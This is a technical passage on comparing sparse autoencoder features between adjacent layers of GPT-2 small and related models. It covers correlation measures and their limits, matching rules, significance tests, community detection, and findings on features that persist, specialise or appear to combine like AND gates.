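The correlation $r$ doesn't change if one feature's activations all double, which is useful because activations tend to be larger at later layers. If both features take only the values 0 and 1, $r$ equals the φ coefficient.

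The uncentred form leaves out the means:

$$c = \frac{\sum_t x_t y_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t x_t^2\,\sum_t y_t^2}}$$

The uncentred correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations. Balcells and colleagues warn that it is unrelated to the cosine similarity of the features' decoder directions. They considered using it but left it out of their main analysis. For rare features, it is almost identical to the Pearson correlation because the mean activations are close to zero. If every nonzero activation in the worked pair were 1, the two measures would differ by about 0.00002. They can differ much more for common features. For example, two independent features that are each active at a constant strength on half of all tokens have an uncentred correlation of 0.5 and a Pearson correlation of 0.

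Activation strength can change the result completely. Suppose the downstream feature has an activation of 10 on each of its 400 tokens, and the upstream feature follows one of three patterns:

| Upstream activation on the 380 shared tokens | On its other 620 tokens | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.15 |

An activation of 2 just reaches the 20% cutoff, so the counts, and therefore the five count-based scores, are the same in all three rows. In the second row, the upstream feature already responds mainly to financial banks and only weakly to other kinds. In the third, it responds mainly to the other kinds. Pearson correlation distinguishes these cases because an activation of 10 carries 25 times the weight of an activation of 2.

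### How high a correlation can go

Unequal densities limit Pearson correlation as well, but what matters is squared activation instead of the number of tokens. Let $D$ be the set of tokens on which the downstream feature has any activation at all. The product $x_t y_t$ is zero everywhere else, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_t x_t y_t = \sum_{t\in D} x_t y_t \le \sqrt{\sum_{t\in D} x_t^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t y_t^2}$$

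Dividing both sides by $\sqrt{\sum_t x_t^2 \sum_t y_t^2}$ leaves

$$c \le \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{t\in D} x_t^2}{\sum_t x_t^2}}$$

The fraction under the root is the share of the upstream feature's squared activation that falls on tokens where the downstream feature fires. For rare features, almost exactly the same limit applies to $r$. A correlation of 0.95 therefore requires a share of at least $0.95^2$, or about 90%. By symmetry, at least about 90% of the downstream feature's squared activation must fall on tokens where the upstream feature fires.

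Suppose a "bank" feature splits into two downstream features, one for money and one for everything else, each with half of the squared activation. The original feature's correlation with either one is at most $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, even if the two together reproduce it exactly. The limit is 0.58 for three equal parts, 0.32 for ten, and 0.1 for 100. Balcells and colleagues set scores below 0.1 to zero.

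Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed through only if its correlation was at least 0.95. If a feature lost a tenth of its squared activation to a new, more specific feature, its correlation with the remainder would be at most 0.949, so it would count as having disappeared. A low best score can therefore mean either that the next layer has no similar feature or that it divides the same tokens among several features. Necessity would help distinguish these cases, since each part of a clean split has a necessity close to 1.

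Squaring the activations also makes Pearson correlation vulnerable to extreme values. Suppose two otherwise unrelated features are each active on ten tokens and share only one, a garbled string. If each feature has an activation of 10 on that string and 1 on its other nine tokens, their correlation is 100/109, or about 0.92. Count-based measures that use the 20% rule would do no better, because only the garbled string would count as active and the Jaccard score would be 1. The best protection for either kind of measure is to require a minimum number of shared tokens and then look at some of them.

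### Measures that allow for splitting

Pearson correlation became a common choice for matching SAE features after *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare two models. The Anthropic team trained two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, and trained an SAE on each. They defined the *activation similarity* of two features as the correlation between their activations on the same text. Over about 41 million tokens, a feature for Arabic script in one model had a correlation of 0.91 with its best match in the other. The median correlation with the best match was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for the models' individual neurons.

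Bricken and colleagues suggested that some scores were low because the two SAEs had split the same features differently. The limit of 0.71 for an even split supports this. A score near the median could come from a loose match between two features or from a perfect match between a feature and one of its halves.

To trace splitting directly, Bricken and colleagues used a different measure, masked cosine similarity. It is the uncentred correlation computed only over the tokens where one of the features fires. They calculated it once for each feature's tokens and kept the higher value. Restricting the tokens removes the ceiling, because over the downstream feature's tokens

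$$c = (\text{masked cosine}) \times \sqrt{\text{share of upstream squared activation on those tokens}}$$

Each half of a perfect split therefore has a masked cosine of 1 with the original, instead of 0.71. The worked pair would score 0.97 if all its activations were equal. This makes the measure good at finding specialised versions of a feature but poor at telling them from exact copies. It is also unreliable for very rare features, since a feature that fires on only one token scores 1 with every feature that fires there. Bricken and colleagues excluded features that fire extremely rarely and linked pairs that scored above about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph readable. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, found that for similar features the scores closely track the cosine similarity of decoder directions, which takes far less computation.

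Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared masked cosine similarity with a weighted form of necessity. They worked with SAEs for image models and looked for pairs within one SAE in which one feature was a special case of the other, such as "tennis racket" and "tennis". Their score is the share of the specific feature's total activation that falls on images where the general feature is also active:

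$$C = \frac{\sum_{t:\,\text{both active}} y_t}{\sum_t y_t}$$

If the downstream feature in the worked pair had an activation of 10 on each of the 380 shared tokens and 2 on each of the other 20, $C$ would be 0.99, compared with an unweighted necessity of 0.95. Grandien and colleagues discarded features active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, then linked pairs that scored at least 0.9.

In the resulting graphs, general features were active alongside their special cases more consistently than in graphs built from masked cosine similarity. This was expected, because $C$ selects pairs for almost exactly this property. A more informative result is that in ordinary SAEs, the activation strengths of linked features often did not rise and fall together, even though the features were active together. Pearson correlation would give such pairs low scores.

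### A comparison within one layer

*The Geometry of Concepts* compared five measures on a single SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B: Jaccard, Dice, overlap, φ and the simple matching coefficient. The simple matching coefficient is the share of cases in which two features are both active or both inactive. It would be useless for matching features token by token, because sparse features are nearly always both inactive. The pair in the worked example would score 0.99994, and two unrelated features of the same densities would score 0.99986.

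The researchers grouped the features by each measure and compared the results with groups based on the features' decoder directions. All five measures produced a group for code and mathematics, but the groups based on φ matched the direction-based groups best. By shuffling the direction-based groups at random, they estimated that the original agreement was 954 standard deviations above chance.

This is good evidence that co-occurrence and geometry are related, but weaker evidence for using φ to match features between layers, because the test concerned broad groups within one layer and counted co-occurrence in blocks of 256 tokens. A feature that fires at random on one token in a thousand would be active in about 23% of these blocks. Two such features, if independent, would have an expected Jaccard score of about 0.13 on blocks, compared with 0.0005 on single tokens. φ's correction for chance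 therefore matters much more with blocks than with single tokens, where chance overlap between rare features is negligible under either measure.

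## Turning similarity scores into links, chains and groups

An analyst with a similarity matrix has to decide which of its 604 million scores count as links. Researchers use four main rules, which can produce different links from the same matrix.

### Four matching rules

Suppose four features at layer 4 have these Pearson correlations with four features at layer 5:

| Layer 4 | "bank" (money) | "bank" (river) | fear or panic | Tuesday |
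|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| fear | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| panic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| French | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Layer 5 has split the "bank" feature in two and merged fear with panic. The French feature has no counterpart at layer 5, and the Tuesday feature has none at layer 4. The rules give the following links, with best match shown in both directions:

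| Rule | Links |
|---|---|
| Every pair scoring at least 0.5 | "bank" to money and to river; fear and panic to "fear or panic" |
| Best match of each layer-4 feature | "bank" to money; fear, panic and French to "fear or panic" |
| Best match of each layer-5 feature | "bank" to money and to river; fear to "fear or panic"; panic to Tuesday |
| Mutual best match | "bank" to money; fear to "fear or panic" |
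| One-to-one assignment | "bank" to money; fear to "fear or panic"; panic to Tuesday; French to river |

Only the cutoff can represent both splitting and merging, because it lets a feature have any number of links, including none. But the result depends on the value chosen. A cutoff of 0.7 would remove the river and panic links, and a cutoff of 0.9 would remove every link.

Linking each layer 4 feature to its best match in layer 5 can represent merging but not splitting, while linking in the other direction can represent only splitting. Either rule links every feature in the layer it starts from, however low the score. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from different models by best match and then had to filter out bad pairs. They removed features that responded mainly to punctuation,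 spaces and the like, and kept a pair only if the two features shared a keyword among the five tokens that activated each most strongly. They also dropped pairs in which several features had the same partner, a filter that would remove merged features if applied between adjacent layers.

Mutual best match keeps a pair of features only if each is the other's best match. This finds the clearest counterparts, but it leaves the river and panic features unlinked, as if they were unrelated to anything in the other layer.

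One-to-one assignment gives every feature exactly one partner and maximises the total score, which here is 1.57. The leftover features end up with partners they barely resemble. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, saw the same problem when matching units between image-recognition networks. If one network has six units for human faces and another has five, the sixth has to pair with an almost unrelated unit. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* notes that, in general, a feature's assigned counterpart may not be very similar to it, so this rule needs a cutoff too.

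*Semantic Convergence* (2025) used a greedy version of one-to-one matching, which repeatedly links the highest-scoring pair whose features are both still free. This can produce different links from the version that maximises the total score. For example, if feature A scores 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y, and feature B scores 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y, the greedy version links A to X and B to Y, for a total of 1.0. The other version links A to Y and B to X, for a total of 1.6. A cutoff of 0.85 would keep one of the greedy links and neither of the others, so a higher total isn't always better for finding close counterparts.

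The choice between best match and one-to-one assignment matters less when the two dictionaries are similar. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs trained on similar activations and found that the matched sets under the two rules overlapped by 97.8%. Dictionaries from adjacent layers are probably less similar, because the block between the layers can split and merge features. Best match also takes much less compute, since it needs only one pass through the matrix. The standard algorithm for an exact assignment takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the dictionary size, or about 15 trillion for 24,576 features. Balagansky and colleagues nevertheless chose one-to-one assignment for their method, which compares SAE weights instead of activations.

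### Choosing the cutoff

Balcells and colleagues used a binary search, starting at 0.5, to find a Pearson cutoff that would separate equivalent features from merely similar ones. At each step, a person took random feature pairs with correlations close to the current cutoff, read GPT-3.5's explanations of both features and decided whether they meant the same thing. They raised or lowered the cutoff based on these judgments and ended near 0.95.

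A search like this depends on only a few decisions. If each step halves the range, it tests cutoffs of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.94 and 0.97, and is then within about 0.03 of the final value. It also can't correct an early mistake, since a wrong "yes" at 0.5 would rule out every higher cutoff.

The bigger weakness is that GPT-3.5's explanations were often wrong, as Balcells and colleagues acknowledge. Features 10/14867 and 11/8681 have a correlation of 0.976, but the first is explained as "proper nouns of people's names" and the second as being about the name "Don". By the limit derived earlier, at least 95% of the first feature's squared activation must fall on tokens where the second fires, so the first can hardly be a general feature for names. Someone who trusted the explanations would conclude that the two features differ and raise the cutoff. Vague explanations can cause the opposite error.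 Features 4/5248 and 5/2804 are both explained as being about seriousness and urgency, yet their Jaccard similarity is only 0.49.

The calibration would be more reliable if people judged whether the two features in each pair are equivalent by comparing the tokens that activate them, without seeing the score. With 50 pairs in each narrow band of correlations, the estimated share of equivalent pairs would have a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points. The analyst could then choose a cutoff for a stated error rate and check whether the same cutoff works at early and late layers.

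*Introduction to correlation networks* (2023), a review of work in brain imaging, genetics and finance, found no consensus in other fields either on how to choose a cutoff, even though results are often sensitive to it. One alternative is to keep the strongest links in each network, up to a fixed share of the total. In GPT-2 small, this would give every pair of layers the same number of links, which would hide any difference in how many features persist. It would also keep weak links wherever correlations are generally low.

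### Comparing scores with chance

A cutoff based on meaning doesn't measure how high scores can get by chance. One way to measure this is to shift the layer-5 activations along the text, so that they line up with layer-4 activations from a different passage, and recompute the scores. The shift preserves each feature's density and tendency to fire in bursts but removes any real token-by-token agreement.

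Bursts make coincidences more common. In *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, Harris (2020) simulated unrelated series that tended to stay in the same state for several steps. A standard test that treats each step as independent usually found a relationship between them. Harris compared each real score with the scores from 38 shifts, 19 in each direction, and declared a relationship only if the real score was higher than all of them. This test found a false relationship in 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs and detected 869 of 1,000 related ones. Shuffling the tokens at random would break up the bursts and make the chance scores too low.

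The size of the shift determines what the test can rule out. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, make this point about correlations between speech and brain recordings, where each way of randomising the data implies a different null hypothesis. After a shift of ten tokens, the two features' activations would usually still come from the same article, so a pair that merely favours sports reports would score about as well as before. Only a pair that activates on the same particular tokens would score noticeably lower. A shift of thousands of tokens would lower the sports pair's score too.

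In GPT-2 small, the shift should also be a multiple of 128 tokens, the length of each sequence, so that first tokens still line up with first tokens. Pairs that match only because of the unusual vector at that position then get high chance scores too. A batch contains exactly 32 sequences, so the program can produce such a shift by multiplying each batch's upstream activations by the previous batch's downstream activations. This requires one more matrix product for each total.

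With so many pairs, even a low error rate lets through many false links. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) built co-activation graphs within single layers of models trained on gene activity, and kept links that would occur by chance less than one time in 1,000. The same standard would let through about 600,000 unrelated pairs from one GPT-2 matrix. It is more practical to compare how many scores are above the cutoff in the real and shifted matrices. If the real matrix has 20,000 and the shifted one has 200, about 1% of the links are probably coincidences. The fair comparison for best matches is with the best matches in the shifted matrix, because the highest of 24,576 chance scores can be far above a typical one.

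The shift test only sets a minimum for the cutoff, and people still have to judge which features are equivalent.

### Why links do not chain safely

Suppose feature A at layer 4 has a link to B at layer 5, and B has a link to C at layer 6. If the two correlations are $a$ and $b$, the correlation between A and C has a lower limit, which the LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* proves:

$$r_{AC} \ge ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

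This limit follows from geometry, because the correlation between two features is the cosine of the angle between their lists of activations, after subtracting each list's mean. A correlation of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18.2 degrees, so two links of that strength put A and C at most 36.4 degrees apart, with a correlation of at least 0.805. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to 45.6 degrees, so two such links allow A and C to be 91 degrees apart, with a correlation slightly below zero. Two equal links guarantee a positive correlation between A and C only if each is above about 0.71.

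Longer chains lose the guarantee even when every link is strong:

| Links of 0.95 in the chain | Lowest possible correlation between the ends | Product of the correlations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 5 | below 0 | 0.77 |
| 11 | below 0 | 0.57 |

The product of the correlations along a chain is the expected correlation between its first and last features if nothing else is known about them. Steady specialisation also produces this value. Suppose all activations are equal and each feature is active on about 90% of the previous one's tokens and on no others. Every link then has a correlation of 0.95, so each feature looks like a near-copy of the previous one, but after 11 links the last feature is active on only about a third of the first one's tokens.

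The lower limit is realistic too. Suppose "panic" and "worry" are equally common. Feature A has an activation of 2 on "panic" and 1 on "worry", B has 1 on both, and C has 1 on "panic" and 2 on "worry". The links from A to B and from B to C both have correlations of about 0.95, but A and C have a correlation of only 0.80. If each link has a correlation of 0.71, the first and last features can be unrelated. For example, a feature for financial banks might merge into a general "bank" feature, which then splits into features that include one for river banks. The financial and river features share no tokens.

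Sufficiency can fall even faster along a chain. Suppose A is active on 100 tokens, B is active on 95 of those and on 1,000 tokens in total, and C is active on 950 of B's tokens. Both sufficiency scores are 0.95, but the 50 tokens where B is active and C is not could all be among A's. C might then be active on only 45 of A's 100 tokens.

The remedy is to measure the similarity between the chain's first and last features directly. Running totals for a few thousand selected pairs take very little memory, while a full matrix for every pair of layers would take far more.

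The same limit is another reason a cutoff of 0.95 can't represent splitting. If one upstream feature has a correlation of 0.95 with two downstream features, those two must correlate at 0.81 or more with each other, so they are near-duplicates.

### Grouping features across layers

Community detection looks for groups of features with many links inside each group and few between groups. Balcells and colleagues used two algorithms, Louvain and Leiden, both of which can search for the grouping with the highest modularity:

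$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \gamma\left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of links in the graph, $L_c$ is the number inside group $c$, and $K_c$ is the sum of its members' link counts. The second term is the share of links expected inside the group if the graph's links were rearranged at random while every feature kept the same number of links. Modularity is high when groups contain more links than expected by chance. The resolution $\gamma$ is usually 1, and higher values give more and smaller groups. In a weighted graph, sums of link weights replace the counts.

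For example, take two chains of three features, one for fear and one for French, with a stray link between their last features, making five links in all. Treating the chains as separate groups gives a modularity of $2 \times (2/5 - (5/10)^2) = 0.3$, while merging them into one group gives 0, so the algorithm should keep them apart.

Louvain begins with every feature in its own group. It moves one feature at a time to whichever neighbouring group raises modularity most, until no move raises it further. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that a node that holds a group together can move elsewhere, leaving the group in disconnected pieces. In their experiments, up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected. Chains of features are especially vulnerable to this, because removing one feature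 from the middle cuts the chain in two.

Traag and colleagues designed Leiden to prevent this. Before collapsing the groups into nodes, it breaks each one into single features and rebuilds it, merging only parts that are well connected. This step can split a group into several nodes, which can then move separately. Leiden guarantees that every final group is connected.

Neither algorithm avoids modularity's tendency to merge small groups in large graphs. At a resolution of 1, merging two groups with $l$ links between them raises modularity whenever $K_1K_2 < 2ml$, where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the groups' total degrees and $m$ is the number of links in the graph. Two chains of six features with one stray link between them have $K_1 = K_2 = 11$, so merging them raises modularity once the graph has 61 links. Weighting the links raises this threshold a little. If the links inside the chains have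 a weight of 0.97 and the stray link 0.1, the threshold is a total weight of about 480, which a graph of 295,000 features could easily exceed. This may be why one Louvain group in GPT-2 small covers two names, "Allen" and "Adams".

The choice of measure can change the groups completely. Take the earlier example of 50 country features that feed into one feature for country names, and suppose that they are equally common, never overlap and always have the same activation:

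| Measure | Score of each pair | Links at a cutoff of 0.1 | Links at a cutoff of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 1.00 | 50 | 50 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.14 | 50 | 0 |
| Necessity | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Sufficiency tends to group specific features around a general one at the next layer, and necessity tends to group them around a general one at the previous layer. A low cutoff also lets in indirect links. If two upstream features correlate at 0.13 and one has a near-copy downstream, the other will probably correlate with that copy at about 0.12, just above the cutoff of 0.1 that Balcells and colleagues used for several of their groups. Keeping the weights reduces the influence of such links, which an unweighted graph would count the same as a perfect match.

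There is also a theoretical objection to using correlations as weights. *Community detection for correlation matrices* (2013) shows that modularity's null model is inconsistent for a full correlation matrix, because correlations constrain one another in ways that ordinary links don't.

The choice of grouping method can determine whether a study finds an effect. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) linked units within layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly their activations correlated, then tested for an effect that depended on the grouping. The effect was significant in 3% of layers with one version of Leiden and in 50% with another. *Router Prior Bias* (2026), which applied Louvain to a co-activation matrix, guarded against this by repeating the analysis with different cutoffs, random seeds and algorithms. An analyst could do the same with features and trust only the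 groups that recur.

Balcells and colleagues note that their algorithms are general-purpose and ignore the division into layers. Their graph has links only between adjacent layers, but standard modularity compares it with a random graph in which any two features can be linked. If each of the 11 pairs of adjacent layers had the same number of links, about 83% of the links expected in the random graph would fall within a layer or between non-adjacent layers, where the real graph can have none. Barber (2007), in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*, corrected this for graphs whose links all run between two sets of nodes, by allowing only such links in the random graph. Lee (2021), in *Refinement for community structures of bipartite networks*, tested the correction on artificial networks with known groups. Both versions of modularity could find the groups, but Barber's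 did so over a wider range of resolutions. For GPT-2 small, the equivalent correction would be to allow links only between adjacent layers in the random graph.

Balcells and colleagues suggest a different change, a penalty for groups with many features in the same layer. This would favour chains with one feature per layer, but it could also break up groups that contain a split feature, since its parts are in the same layer.

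## What the similarity matrices of GPT-2 small showed

More than half of the features in GPT-2 small have no near-copy in the next layer. Balcells and colleagues published that result in October 2024, along with examples of features that become more specialised, combine like logic gates or form groups across layers. The count covers all 12 dictionaries, but the researchers selected the examples, which show that a pattern occurs but not how often.

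### Passing through, appearing and disappearing

At a Pearson cutoff of 0.95, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to about 80% in the later layers. At 80%, about 4,900 of a layer's 24,576 features carry over to the next. Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers may build up features that the model uses later and then drops from the residual stream.

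One feature that does persist responds to the word "panic":

| Feature | Correlation with the next layer's feature | Subject, according to the automatic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0/21891 | 0.97 | Panic, anxiety |
| 1/19235 | 0.99 | Strong fear, alarm |
| 2/20272 | 0.99 | The word "panic" itself |
| 3/18762 | 0.99 | Fear, distress |
| 4/17895 | 0.98 | Urgency, crisis |
| 5/21017 | 0.96 | Panic as a concept |

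GPT-3.5 probably described one pattern in six ways, although its explanations shift from anxiety to alarm to crisis and back. A correlation of 0.98 requires at least 96% of each feature's squared activation to fall on tokens where the other fires, so neighbouring features in the chain respond to nearly the same words.

The scores are weaker evidence about the whole chain. The five correlations between layers 0 and 5 have a product of 0.92, but they guarantee only that the correlation between 0/21891 and 5/21017 is at least 0.64. Measuring that pair directly would show how much the feature changed.

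Long chains are easy to find even if most features don't last. If half the features persisted at each step, regardless of how long they had already lasted, one in 32, or about 770, would survive five steps. Features for a single word probably persist more often than this, and features that depend on context less often.

Balcells and colleagues point out that pass-through features take up dictionary entries without adding new information. They expect that SAEs covering several layers could avoid this duplication.

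### How the count depends on the cutoff

The cutoff of 0.95 is strict, and the share of features that change depends heavily on it. At a cutoff of 1, almost no features pass through. At 0.2 or lower, many features each have more than ten counterparts at the next layer.

The cutoff also determines how a split or a merger enters the count. The correlations in this table follow from the limits on Pearson correlation derived earlier, for clean splits and mergers:

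| What happens between the layers | Correlations | Count at 0.95 | Count at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature continues almost unchanged | 0.98 | 1 passes through | 1 passes through |
| A feature loses a tenth of its squared activation to a new feature | 0.949 and 0.32 | 1 disappears, 2 appear | 1 passes through, 1 appears |
| A feature splits into equal halves | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 disappears, 2 appear | 1 passes through |
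| Two equal features merge | 0.71 and 0.71 | 2 disappear, 1 appears | 2 pass through |
| A feature has no counterpart | near 0 | 1 disappears | 1 disappears |

A "bank" feature that splits into money and river features counts as one disappearance and two appearances at the 0.95 cutoff, even though the next layer still distinguishes every token that the original feature did. High turnover alone therefore can't show whether the model keeps discarding old information and computing new information or keeps refining what it already has.

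The numbers of appearing and disappearing features are not independent, because the dictionaries are all the same size and most matches at a cutoff of 0.95 are close to one-to-one. If 10,000 features at layer 4 have a partner at layer 5, about 10,000 features at layer 5 have a partner at layer 4, which leaves about 14,600 unmatched at each layer. The two unmatched counts would stay nearly equal even if the model represented far more concepts at layer 5 than at layer 4.

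The rise to 80% in the later layers fits other evidence that the representation in GPT-2 small changes sharply near the end. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applied an SAE trained on layer 8 to the residual stream at other layers without retraining. The SAE left 14% of the variance unexplained at layer 8, 30% at layer 7 and 25% at layer 9, but 138% at layer 10. A figure above 100% means the reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average vector.

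That jump doesn't necessarily mean that thousands of features changed. One of the SAE's features was active on 1–3% of tokens at layer 8 and on 84–99% at layer 10, which suggests that a shift affecting nearly all tokens caused part of the failure. A constant shift or a change of scale would disrupt an SAE trained on another layer but wouldn't lower the correlation between features of SAEs trained separately on each layer. Some of the late turnover may come from the dictionaries rather than the model.

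### Counts on newer models

Later studies have tracked features through newer models, but mostly by comparing decoder directions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used the same GPT-2 SAEs and a set for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. They counted a feature as persisting if some feature at the next layer had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. Their results differ from the 2024 count:

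| Study | Model | Test for a match | Features changed from layer 0 to 1 | Features changed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Correlation of at least 0.95 | More than half | Rises to about 80% |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Cosine of at least 0.3 | 87% | 16% from layer 1 to 2, then 30–40% |
| Cho and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Cosine of at least 0.3 | 83% | 52% from layer 1 to 2, then under 5% |

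The percentages aren't directly comparable. Two directions with a cosine of 0.3 are 73 degrees apart, so a feature can change a lot and still pass the cosine test. It is more puzzling that the largest change in GPT-2 small by the cosine test is at the first step, where co-activation gives many excellent matches, including the first link in the "panic" chain.

Both results could be right, because a feature for a single word can fire on the same tokens at layers 0 and 1 even if the first block changes the direction that represents the word. The correlation between the two layers' features would then stay high while their cosine similarity fell. Cho and colleagues found that 91% of the single-word features in GPT-2 small are at layer 0, so this could affect many of the layer's clearest matches.

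The late layers of Gemma 2 2B show the opposite trend to the 2024 result. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) matched each feature to the most similar decoder directions in the previous layer's residual stream and in the outputs of the attention layer and MLP. They ran four datasets through the model and recorded which of these predecessors were active with the feature. After layer 18, fewer features had an active predecessor only in the MLP output, and more had one only in the previous layer's residual stream. They concluded that fewer new features emerge late in the model and that most carry over from earlier layers.

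The trend might differ because of the models or the tests. Gemma 2 2B has more than twice as many blocks as GPT-2 small, so each block may do less of the computation. Repeating the Pearson count on Gemma over a large corpus would help tell which explanation is right. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) correlated features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B, but over the tokens of one prompt at a time, which doesn't give a corpus-wide count. For now, the 80% figure applies to GPT-2 small, Bloom's SAEs and a correlation of 0.95.

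### Features that become more specialised

Feature 2/24349 responds to the word "evidence" in several contexts, including court cases, scientific data and the causes of economic events. Two layers later, 4/8314 responds to it mainly in court cases. Balcells and colleagues found both features in a group built from necessity scores, and report that the later features in such groups seem to divide the tokens of the earlier, general feature into mutually exclusive contexts. In another group, 5/16673 responds to "special" in various contexts, while 7/5871 responds to "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials.

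This makes sense for a transformer, because the token "evidence" is the same in a court report and a physics paper. An early layer can recognise the word before attention has brought in enough context to tell the two uses apart. Balcells and colleagues don't have a theory of how the model makes this distinction. They suggest comparing the decoder directions of the general and the specific feature, then looking for the difference in the model's weights.

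The similarity matrices support only part of the description because they compare only adjacent layers. Features 2/24349 and 4/8314 are connected through layer 3, and strong necessity scores on both steps don't guarantee a strong score between these two features.

The matrices don't compare features within a layer, so they can't show that the specialised features exclude each other. That would require counting the tokens on which both features in a pair are active. Suppose the general "evidence" feature is active on 1,000 tokens, and features for courts and science each have a sufficiency of 0.4 with it. The two specialised features could be active on the same 400 tokens or on two separate sets of 400. If both sufficiency scores were 0.6, they would have to share at least 200 tokens.

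High necessity with low sufficiency doesn't always mean specialisation. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, linked features across four layers of Pythia-160M, a model from the research group EleutherAI. Each link had to have high necessity, show at least twice the overlap expected by chance, and hold up in at least 80% of random resamples of the data. In a core network of 51 long-lasting features, 99.6% of the 916 links joined features that shared fewer than half of their eight most strongly activating tokens.

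One feature in that network responds to sentence openers such as "Although" and "However". Its firing pattern contains those of seven other broad features, but the researchers judged only three of these to be specialisations. The other four tend to occur in the same places. Stecher and colleagues studied features active on at least 0.5% of tokens. These fire several times as often as the average feature in GPT-2 small, and broad features overlap more easily. The "evidence" and "special" features would probably hold up if someone checked their tokens, since each family shares a word. But an analyst who lists every link with high necessity as a specialisation, without looking at the tokens, could be wrong about most of them.

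### Apparent AND gates

A more ambitious claim is that some features work like logic gates. An AND gate would be active only when both its inputs are, and an OR gate when at least one is. In the toy example of an AND gate, French words for fear activate a feature built from "French" and "fear".

Balcells and colleagues looked for AND gates among downstream features with exactly two upstream features of very high necessity. Two of their examples have necessity scores of at least 0.999:

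| Upstream features | Downstream feature |
|---|---|
| 1/9238, places in the Baltic region; 1/12192, place names, especially in Estonia, and people in legal matters | 2/20513, mentions of Estonia |
| 1/1411, animals, specifically sheep; 1/13700, the word "Lamb" next to a specific suffix | 2/1218, mentions of lamb |

They reason that a necessity of 0.99 makes an upstream feature "99% necessary" for the downstream one. If two upstream features are each inactive on at most 1% of the tokens where the downstream feature is active, both are active on at least 98% of those tokens. For scores of 0.999, this lower bound is 99.8%. The bound falls as more upstream features are added, reaching 90% for ten features with scores of 0.99.

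That arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that both upstream features are active whenever the downstream feature is. An AND gate also requires the converse, that the downstream feature is active whenever both upstream features are. Suppose two upstream features always fire together, on 1,000 tokens that mention Estonia, and a downstream feature fires only on the 100 of those that are in sports reports. Both necessity scores are 1, yet the downstream feature is inactive on 90% of the tokens where both upstream features are active. Something else, presumably the sports context, determines when it fires.

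The missing number is the share of tokens with both upstream features active on which the downstream feature is active too. Call the upstream features A and B and the downstream feature D:

$$P(D \mid A, B) = \frac{n_{ABD}}{n_{AB}}$$

$n_{AB}$ is the number of tokens on which A and B are both active, and $n_{ABD}$ is the number on which A, B and D are all active. In an AND gate, the share $n_{ABD}/n_{AB}$ should be close to 1, but in the Estonia sports example it is 0.1.

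A high share isn't enough by itself. If A, B and D are copies of one feature, it equals 1 although nothing has been combined. D must also be much likelier to fire when A and B are both active than when we know only that one of them is. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, used a score that measures this:

$$I = \mathbb{E}[z \mid A,B] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid B] + \mathbb{E}[z]$$

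In this formula, $z$ is the activation of D, and each term is the average of $z$ over the tokens on which the listed features are active, except the last, which is the average over all tokens. Droste and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of $z$, which doesn't affect the sign of the score. If D takes only the values 0 and 1, the averages are the shares of tokens on which it fires, so the score is easy to calculate from counts.

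In each of the following cases, D is active on 100 of 10 million tokens and has a necessity of 1 with both A and B:

| Relationship | A active | B active | Both active | Sufficiency of A | Sufficiency of B | $P(D \mid A,B)$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| A and B always coincide, D is narrower | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
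| D copies A, B is broader | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| All three are copies | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

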